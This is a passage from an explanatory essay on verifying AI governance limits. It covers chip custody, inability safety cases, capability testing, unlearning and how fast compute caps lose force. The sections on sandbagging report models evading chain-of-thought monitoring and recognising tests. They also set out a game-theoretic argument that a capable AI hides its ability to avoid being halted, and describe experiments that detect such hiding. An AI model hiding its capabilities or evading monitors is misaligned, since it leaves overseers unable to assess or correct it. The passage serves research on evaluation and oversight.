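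Another approach is to make any further copies useless. A flexHEG could encrypt the weights before they leave the device, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. A thief who took the 200-gigabyte file couldn't use it. Inspectors would no longer have to find every copy, but they would have to be sure that the keys had stayed inside the sealed devices. That may be easier, since the keys never need to leave. Parts of the technology exist, but when Petrie and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025, the available version of Confidential Computing for Nvidia's chips couldn't yet protect work spread over several chips, as it is with the largest models.

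Custody works best if it starts before training begins. If the developer trains the model inside sealed devices, the weights have never existed in readable form anywhere else. If the model has already been stored on ordinary computers for a year, the log can include only the copies that somebody knows about and discloses.

### Showing that there is nothing else

Each of these certificates relies on a claim that something doesn't exist, such as another chip, extra memory, a second cable, a forgotten account or another copy of the AI. To rule out another chip, inspectors would have to look everywhere one could be, including in other people's buildings. Random sampling doesn't help, because inspectors can sample only the chips they have been told about.

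Inspectors can support a claim that a country has no hidden data centre by searching for one and finding nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a data centre if one existed. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a hidden data centre, and that their search would find it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 11 per cent. If a second, equally good and independent search also finds nothing, it falls to 6 per cent. Satellite images, financial records and tips from suppliers can all help. A determined government could put its data centre underground or even under the sea, but it would then need specialist builders, who might reveal it.

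Inspectors can rule out hidden chips without searching everywhere if they track every chip from the factory until it is destroyed, because a missing chip leaves a gap in the records. This works only for chips made after the tracking began. Inspectors would have to trace older chips through sales records, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. The method doesn't work for model weights once a readable copy has leaked, because more copies can then be made anywhere.

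A cheater will look for the weakest check. If inspections have a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse of declared chips but only a 40 per cent chance of finding hidden ones, anyone planning a violation will hide some chips, and the whole system is about 40 per cent reliable. Better sensors in the declared data centres wouldn't change that, so inspectors would do better to spend the money on tracking chips or rewarding informants.

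Humans who want to limit an AI on their own premises can keep records from the start, because they ordered the chips, drew up the plans and can decide what happens to the weights from the first day of training. They may also be able to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off, an option the draft treaty reserves for chips whose use nobody can verify.

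## Can anyone certify that a model lacks a capability?

Inspectors can measure chips, memory and cables, and can confirm that a chip is switched off, but nobody can look inside a model and confirm that it is unable to break into a bank. Inspectors have to infer that a model lacks a skill from what happens when someone asks it to use that skill, and a model can fail for many reasons besides inability.

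When a model breaks into a test server, testers know it can break into that server, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every hundred attempts. If testers let it try 20 times, there is an 82 per cent chance that they will see only failures. A criminal who lets it try 500 times will almost certainly see it succeed at least once.

### Inability arguments

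*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could give for an AI system's safety into four groups. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is only that it couldn't do so given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't. In a deference argument, humans rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as AI becomes more capable.

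To make an inability argument, a developer first asks a red team, people who play the part of attackers, to list ways that users or the AI itself could cause a disaster. The red team then designs proxy tasks that are safer to run than a real attack but that any AI capable of such an attack could do. Finally, the developer shows that the AI fails these tasks even after being trained specifically to do them.

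That failure proves inability only if several other things are true. The training must be good enough to bring out the skill if it is there. The AI must not acquire the skill later, while people are using it. This is a persistence condition like those for uranium. And the red team must be roughly as inventive as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues think this last claim could be hard to justify, because users can combine a model with other software in more ways than any red team will try.

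### From a broad claim to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline how to argue that a model lacks the capability for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The template starts with a claim too vague to test and breaks it into smaller claims until tests can settle them.

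The template's top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It addresses familiar and novel attacks separately. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer would rely on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline.

For familiar attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what they would target. One example is a person with technical skills but no security training who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer would have to show that the model can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ways of causing serious harm, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This inference is less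 reliable for AI than for people, because a model may fail at an easy task and succeed at a hard one.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Ideally, the developer would also have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises, to learn which scores correspond to which levels of skill. The argument ultimately rests on a claim that a test can support, namely that the model did not score above the apprentice's level in a particular set-up.

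Goemans and colleagues also list what they call defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. These are the main ones:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the attacks that matter | Research by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The developer can contain novel attacks | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Harm may spread faster than anyone responds, or the developer may not want to withdraw a profitable model |
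| The exercises represent real attacks | Expert opinion and trials with people | The developer may choose exercises the model is bad at |
| Testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the testing, reviewed by outsiders | Attackers may have better tools or private training data |
| The model wasn't underperforming on purpose | Further training on correct solutions | The training may fail to bring out a hidden skill |

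The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If the five claims in the table were independent and each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 77 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers an inability argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which AISI helped write, warns that confidence should fall as test results approach the dangerous level. Suppose that level is 60 points and better prompts could add 10. They could push a model that scored 55 past the dangerous level, but not one that scored 15. Scores therefore need a safety margin, for the same reason that caps on compute do.

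Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to the whole approach. Aircraft are safe, they note, because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the planes don't crash in tests. They argue that a safety case for AI should likewise begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. They also find that the cyber template lacks an argument connecting its evidence of monitoring to its claim about novel attacks. Their criticism is fair but hard to act on while developers don't know which skills a model's design will produce.

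### What developers still claimed in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. By November 2026, OpenAI could no longer use the cyber template for its newest models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI rates both Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level, and High for biological and chemical capabilities.

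The remaining inability claims are narrower. OpenAI rates the models High for biology, which is still below Critical. Mowshowitz also doubts that either model should count as Critical, though he isn't confident. OpenAI judges that Sol does not reach High for AI self-improvement, but it no longer claims this for Astra.

The tests behind such ratings have become more indirect as models have improved. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which the model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model couldn't remember the answers. A good score would suggest that the model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test, but making a weapon would take several further steps, and 21 results is a very small sample.

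Anthropic argued in early 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show a lack of skill. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who knew the model well but worked for the company that wanted to release it.

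Anthropic dropped another claim when it released Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed its threshold for helping with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had also begun to put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging overall risk. In its safety assessment, Google also couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had crossed several of the company's thresholds, as Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

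For several later models, Anthropic compared the new model with an earlier one. In May, *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) made a similar claim in June, and *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) said in July that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These claims are easier to support, because both models can take the same tests and the older one has a record of use. But if Anthropic underestimated the older model, it will underestimate the newer one too. A model that is no better overall could still be much better at one dangerous task.

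In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills to misbehave without anyone noticing. The limitations it listed included that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believed and might change suddenly as models grow.

The same report revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Commenting on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that its thresholds miss. Both responses may be sensible, but outsiders can't rely on a certificate of "no more than *X*" if the developer can choose a new *X* after seeing the result.

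### Why a model might fail a test it could pass

A model that doesn't answer a question may be refusing rather than unable to answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to organisations it had approved. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the main results from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

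GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have identical weights, but on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent and Astra scored 63.3 per cent. Astra's lower score can't reflect less knowledge. It refused 29.2 per cent of the questions, compared with 9.4 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI treats a score of 80 per cent as an indication of High capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 falls just short of that if refusals count as wrong answers, but scores 85.0 per cent if they count as right ones. OpenAI reports the second figure because training a model to refuse can hide its knowledge. A tester who wants an upper limit on a model's knowledge has to make cautious choices like this one.

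The testers may also not have tried hard enough. They can improve a model's score by rewording the task, giving it a web browser, running it inside a program that breaks the work into steps, or training it on examples. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep trying to raise the score until further effort brings little improvement and no known method would predictably bring more. Even then, an attacker with a private collection of software weaknesses could train the model better than the testers did.

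Tools added after the test cause a similar problem. The certificate covers a model with the software it had at the time, but someone may connect it to better software a month later without changing its weights. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, because the model had used web search in that test and the models it was compared with had not. The difference was small, but a tool made for the task could make a larger one. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching for such tools and repeating the assessment when they appear.

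A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic studied this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being under evaluation. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, particularly going along with harmful instructions. The experiment tested what the model was willing to do, not what it was able to do, but a model that can tell tests from ordinary use could also adjust how well it performs.

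This awareness seems to be growing. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz reports that it is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon. Testers sometimes read a model's written reasoning for evidence that it is holding back, but in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on some biology tests and worries about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a capability test. A slight drop could equally be due to chance, and testers can't tell from the scores alone which it was.

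### Why even a friendly AI might hide its ability

An AI has a reason to sandbag if it expects a good score to get it halted. Mohseni analyses a game in which humans don't know how capable the AI is. The AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or not, and its capability is independent of its alignment. A highly capable AI can show its ability or accept a penalty to hide it. Humans see the result of an evaluation, which detects only some of the AIs that hide their ability, and then decide whether to halt the AI.

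Suppose an AI values continuing at 10 and being halted at 0. Hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 3, and the evaluation catches 60 per cent of hiders. A capable AI that shows its ability is halted and gets 0. One that hides has a 40 per cent chance of continuing, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, and it hides. An aligned AI makes the same choice, because it also values the good it could do for people and so gets at least as much from continuing. Catching an AI hiding its ability therefore doesn't show that it is misaligned.

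Mohseni proves that every highly capable AI will hide, whatever its alignment, if three conditions hold. (Strictly, he proves this for equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

1. Humans would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable but not whether it was aligned. For example, letting it continue might be worth 20 to them if it is aligned and −100 if it isn't. With a 30 per cent chance of misalignment, they can expect −16, so they halt.
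2. Hiding costs the AI less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of not getting caught. In the example, 3 is less than 4.
3. Highly capable AIs aren't so common that humans would distrust even an AI that looks weak. If a weak AI is worth 10 to humans, the limit in this example is 61 per cent of all AIs.

The second condition suggests a remedy. If the evaluation caught 80 per cent of hiders, a misaligned AI could expect 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 from hiding, so it would have no reason to hide. An aligned AI might still hide if it expected to do enough good.

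Mohseni concludes that when the conditions hold, evaluation doesn't reveal capability. It can still provide some information by catching AIs that hide their capability. If 20 per cent of AIs in the example are highly capable, about 9 per cent of those that appear weak will be highly capable. That drop comes entirely from detecting the hiding, not from the AIs' scores.

The result applies only to an AI that foresees the halt, wants to continue and can fake a low score. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Most developers' rules call for stronger safeguards at a capability threshold rather than a permanent halt. This gives an AI less reason to hide its capabilities, but it still has some reason if it dislikes the safeguards. A cap on chips avoids the problem because inspectors can count chips without the AI's cooperation.

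### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tried to catch sandbagging in models they had trained to do it. A red team prepared five models, some of which would underperform in certain conditions. A blue team then tried to work out which ones by studying the models' answers, examining their internal activity or training them further.

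The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Changing the prompts didn't dependably restore the hidden ability. Detectors that read the models' internal activity were more promising, but the red team could mislead simple versions. Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance every time. But the honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

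That ambiguity isn't a serious problem for someone certifying a limit, who needs to know what the model can do but not its motives. It therefore makes sense to train every model on the task before testing it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) tried another approach in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They made small random changes to a model's weights, which normally lowers its score. Some sandbagging models scored higher instead, presumably because the changes disrupted whatever was suppressing their performance.

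Both experiments used models that people had made to underperform, and an AI that learned to underperform by itself might hide its skills differently. Training on demonstrations also requires someone who can demonstrate the task. Testers can do that for a security exercise but not for designing a weapon that no human has thought of, which is the ability people would most like to rule out.

### Removing the knowledge

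A developer could try to make sure the model never learns a skill, instead of testing whether the skill is missing. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who mention changes to training as part of the evidence a safety case should include. If a model has never seen the relevant facts, that gives an explanation for its failure on the test other than pretending.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The researchers filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words and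 word fragments) of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models whose developers had tried to add protection after the main training.

A cheaper alternative is unlearning, training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but it has been much easier to reverse. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. The step counts in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the models and training set-ups differed, but the gap is very large.

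Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on others from the set, which nobody could have inferred from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Since the retraining hadn't supplied those answers, they must have been in the weights all along. Unlearning had mostly trained the models not to use the information, much as refusal training does.

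Newer methods try to match the robustness of filtering with fewer resources. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues damage the weights of a copy of an unlearned model, then train the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. Those answers no longer contain the unwanted knowledge, so the copy doesn't relearn it. In tests on small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues steer the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network during training and then delete that part. Their model took seven times as many steps to relearn the material as one treated with a standard unlearning method.

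### What a relearning experiment certifies

An experiment of this kind supports a claim with the same form as other certified limits:

> After further training on up to *N* tokens of relevant text, model *M* scored no higher than *s* on test *Q*.

This kind of claim is more useful than a claim that the model lacks the skill, because it includes how much effort somebody spent trying to restore it. It also gives a rough breakout time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights require about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A single modern AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in less than nine hours. The computation is therefore a weak barrier. Collecting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens would fill more than two thousand books, and few people have that much specialised material.

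The certificate doesn't cover training with twice as much text, better-chosen text or a more efficient method. It also holds only if nobody supplies the knowledge while the model is in use. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a model with a search engine could look up what its developer had removed. A verifier would have to check the model's network access as well as its training data.

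Filtering also works better for some skills than for others. A filter can recognise the facts that make up a recipe, and a model may have no other way to learn them. Breaking into computers takes the same understanding of software as repairing them, so filtering out everything useful for an attack would probably produce a model that programs poorly. A model with enough knowledge of general biology might also infer some of the missing facts, which a test of recall wouldn't reveal.

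## How fast does a fixed compute cap lose its force?

Like a relearning experiment, which covers only the training methods the testers used, a compute cap weakens as methods improve. Suppose an agreement limits every training run to 10^24 operations, and a dangerous model would take 10^26. The safety margin, the ratio of the compute a violation needs to the compute the cap allows, is 100. If better methods divide the required compute by three each year, the margin falls to 33 after one year, 11 after two and about 1.2 after four.

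In general, if the margin starts at *m* and the need falls by a factor *g* each year, a violation after *t* years takes *m*/*g*^*t* times the capped amount. The cap stops ruling out the violation when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when:

> *t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

The table gives the result in years for several rates that researchers have estimated.

| Margin at the start | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
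|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Each tenfold cut in the cap adds the same amount of time, which is 2.1 years if *g* is 3 but less than seven months if *g* is 60. The people who set the cap also have to guess the margin *m*, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If they assume a margin of 100 and the true margin is 10, a cap expected to last 4.2 years when *g* is 3 will last only 2.1.

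### Where the rates come from

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They started from a formula for a language model's error when it predicts text:

> *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the error, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text shrinks the last two terms, but not *E*. The researchers then let the "effective" values of *N* and *D* grow exponentially with the year of release, so that a later model counts as larger than an earlier one with the same number of weights. They fitted this formula to models from 2012 to 2023 and worked out how much less computation the later methods needed to reach the same error.

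Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 by another route. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, *C*, and split each model's capability into a part due to computation and a part due to methods and data:

> *C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is the computation used in training, *k* measures how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparisons between models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so each year developers could have reached the same capability with about one-sixth of the computation, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

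Only three families of models, all made by Meta, had enough data to estimate *k*. Small errors in *k* have a large effect because *k* is in an exponent. One family implied a rate of 4 and another a rate of 20, and the full uncertainty range was 1 to 50.

The rates of 16 and 60 come from a 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI's technical governance team also wrote the draft treaty. For each of several capability levels, Aaron Scher measured how quickly the record for the smallest training run to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60.

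The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to nearly 30,000, which is a reason to distrust the average. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high average on two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation for their level of ability. Scher removed both and got an average of 44 and the same median. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. Scher and the critic nevertheless made similar forecasts for the following year, a 20-fold fall and a roughly 13-fold fall.

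Ho gives a more recent figure in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, but he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Source | What it covers | Estimate of *g* | Range | Years that a margin of 100 lasts |
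|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | The main stage of training, on large amounts of text | 3 | 1.5–64 | 4.2 (1.1 to 11.4) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly the main stage | 6 | 1–50 | 2.6 (1.2 to unlimited) |
| MIRI, overall view | All training, when catching up with earlier models | 20 | 2–200 | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | All training | 10 | 2–50 | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |

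The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a 95 per cent interval, the second is a spread across model families, and the last two are 80 per cent intervals based partly on judgement. Ho also led or wrote three of the four, so they aren't independent. A government that wanted to be safe under any of them would still have to assume that a hundredfold margin might last only a year.

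### Catching up and breaking new ground

MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures how fast developers match a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that it is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. In an early example that Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation. *GATE* (2025), a study of the economics of AI automation, also suggests that progress may be faster at reducing the computation that existing capabilities need than at creating new ones.

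The right *g* for a cap therefore depends on whether anyone has already trained the dangerous model. If an unrestricted developer has done so, before or after the agreement began, others can learn from that model and the catch-up rate applies. If nobody has and the cap covers everyone, there is no such model to distil, and a lower rate is more plausible. If a government caps private developers but lets its own laboratory train without limit, the cap may lose its force quickly, especially if outsiders can use the laboratory's models.

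### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates also come from years when developers were increasing the computation used for training four- to fivefold each year. This matters because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared older and newer methods at different scales. A modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

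The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text accounted for 88 per cent of the reconstructed efficiency gains for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other innovations tested helped about equally at every scale, but together they made training less than ten times as efficient.

A Transformer's advantage over an old LSTM grows with scale, so the usual estimates count training a bigger Transformer as algorithmic progress even if the developer invents nothing. Under a cap nobody can train a bigger one, so this part of *g* would disappear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates from Gundlach's study as factors of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. A margin of 100 would last 11 years at the first rate and 5 years at the second.

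This is the best reason to hope that caps last longer than the first table suggests, but the evidence is thin. None of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations, so the conclusions about 10^23 extend the trend by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. Ho points out that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks the more likely explanation is better data, which a compute cap doesn't restrict.

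### What else could change the rate

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a cap might slow the research that erodes it. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. But he also cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more than 10^21 operations to develop, a thousandth of the draft treaty's cap. A ban on large training runs would make it harder to find out which ideas work at scale, but plenty of research could continue.

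Progress may also approach a floor, an amount of computation that no method can reduce further. If the floor for training a dangerous AI is above the cap, the cap never stops working. Algorithms for ordinary tasks such as sorting lists provide a precedent. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that researchers improved 34 per cent of known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, possibly because some were already as good as they could be. Mathematicians can prove where the floor is for sorting, but nobody has a comparable proof for training a dangerous AI, so relying on a floor means assuming that one exists above the cap.

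Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers or by giving it better tools. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched the test scores of models trained with roughly ten times as much computation. If a new method of this kind replaces a factor *s* of training, the formula becomes:

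> *t* = ln(*m*/*s*) / ln(*g*)

With a margin of 100 and a *g* of 6, a tenfold saving cuts the life of the cap from 2.6 years to 1.3. Two such savings would use up the margin at once. The model still needs chips for the extra thinking, so a second cap on the computation it uses while running could limit the loss.

### Can research accelerate while compute stays fixed?

If AI systems do the research, *g* itself may rise. Imagine that they make progress ten times as fast, so that the field gets through ten years of improvements in one. A cap that would have lasted 2.6 years then lasts about three months. (At that speed *g* isn't 60 but 6^10, or about 60 million.)

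Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Automating research isn't enough to cause one, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AIs get better at finding them. In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

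> return on research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return on research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple each year, which gives a return of 1. A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the Rosetta Stone paper, when its algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient. Each point of capability must therefore add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

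No one has measured that quantity directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, but also that the return per point is rising. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but could start to soon.

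This conclusion depends on which estimate of *g* they use. If algorithms improve 10 times a year, as Ho guesses, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return on research is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate for today. But research effort may also have been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

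Other evidence also suggests that research could accelerate. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models Anthropic released in 2025. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

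The evidence against a rapid loss of force is mostly about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If ideas need that much testing, more AI researchers with the same chips may spend much of their time waiting for results. Progress could also come in spurts. If AI can improve a process that uses half the computation in a training run but not the process that uses the other half, even reducing the first half to zero would only halve the total.

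Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance that automating AI research would make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient within a year. At that pace, a hundredfold margin would last less than five months.

A cap on the size of training runs is also looser than the fixed compute in this model. A developer could obey the cap and still use revenue from its AI to buy more chips every year for experiments and for running AI researchers. To hold compute fixed as the model assumes, an agreement would also have to limit the total number of chips.

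### The warning runs out before the cap does

A cap can become useless as a source of warning long before it stops ruling out a violation. In the earlier example, a party needed 12 months to break out, and inspectors and enforcers needed 8 months to find the violation and respond. If breakout time is proportional to the computation a violation needs, then after *t* years it is 12/*g*^*t* months. It reaches 8 months when:

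> *t* = ln(12/8) / ln(*g*)

This takes about 4.4 months with a *g* of 3, 2.7 months with a *g* of 6, and just over one month with a *g* of 60. Continuous inspection would remove the three-month wait between visits, but analysis and response would still take 5 months. With a *g* of 3, breakout time would fall to 5 months in less than 10 months.

Breakout time may shrink more slowly than this, since better algorithms don't speed up construction. If building a data centre takes 4 of the 12 months and only the other 8 shrink, the warning lasts 7.6 months at a *g* of 3. Breakout time could also shrink faster. A party that triples its chips each year while its algorithms become three times as efficient would use up the spare time in 2.2 months. The people who run an agreement therefore have to keep updating its inspection schedule.

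### Two proposed caps

In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes capping all the computation that goes into an AI's output at 10^27 operations. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit.

| | Keep the Future Human | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Above 10^27 operations in total | Training above 10^24 operations |
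| Reporting or monitoring | Reports required above 10^25 | Approval and monitoring required above 10^22 |
| Limits on running a model | 10^20 operations a second | Inspectors monitor how owners use their chips |
| Changing the cap | "adjustable as appropriate" | During negotiations or after the agreement takes effect |

The thousandfold difference adds 6.3 years at a *g* of 3 and 1.7 years at a *g* of 60. To gain this time, the draft treaty has to ban training runs that developers were already doing in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Aguirre intends his cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence and doesn't expect it to prevent every dangerous AI. He would combine it with strict legal liability and a licensing system. His limit on operations per second also addresses the problem of developers having models think longer instead of training them more.

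Both proposals allow for the decay. Aguirre says better algorithms may require a lower limit or make computation "largely irrelevant", in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly. A council of the United States and China would govern the draft treaty at first, partly because fewer parties can agree on changes more quickly. But neither proposal lowers the cap automatically. A party that benefits from the old limit could delay a change, and the margin might be gone before the others overcame its objections.

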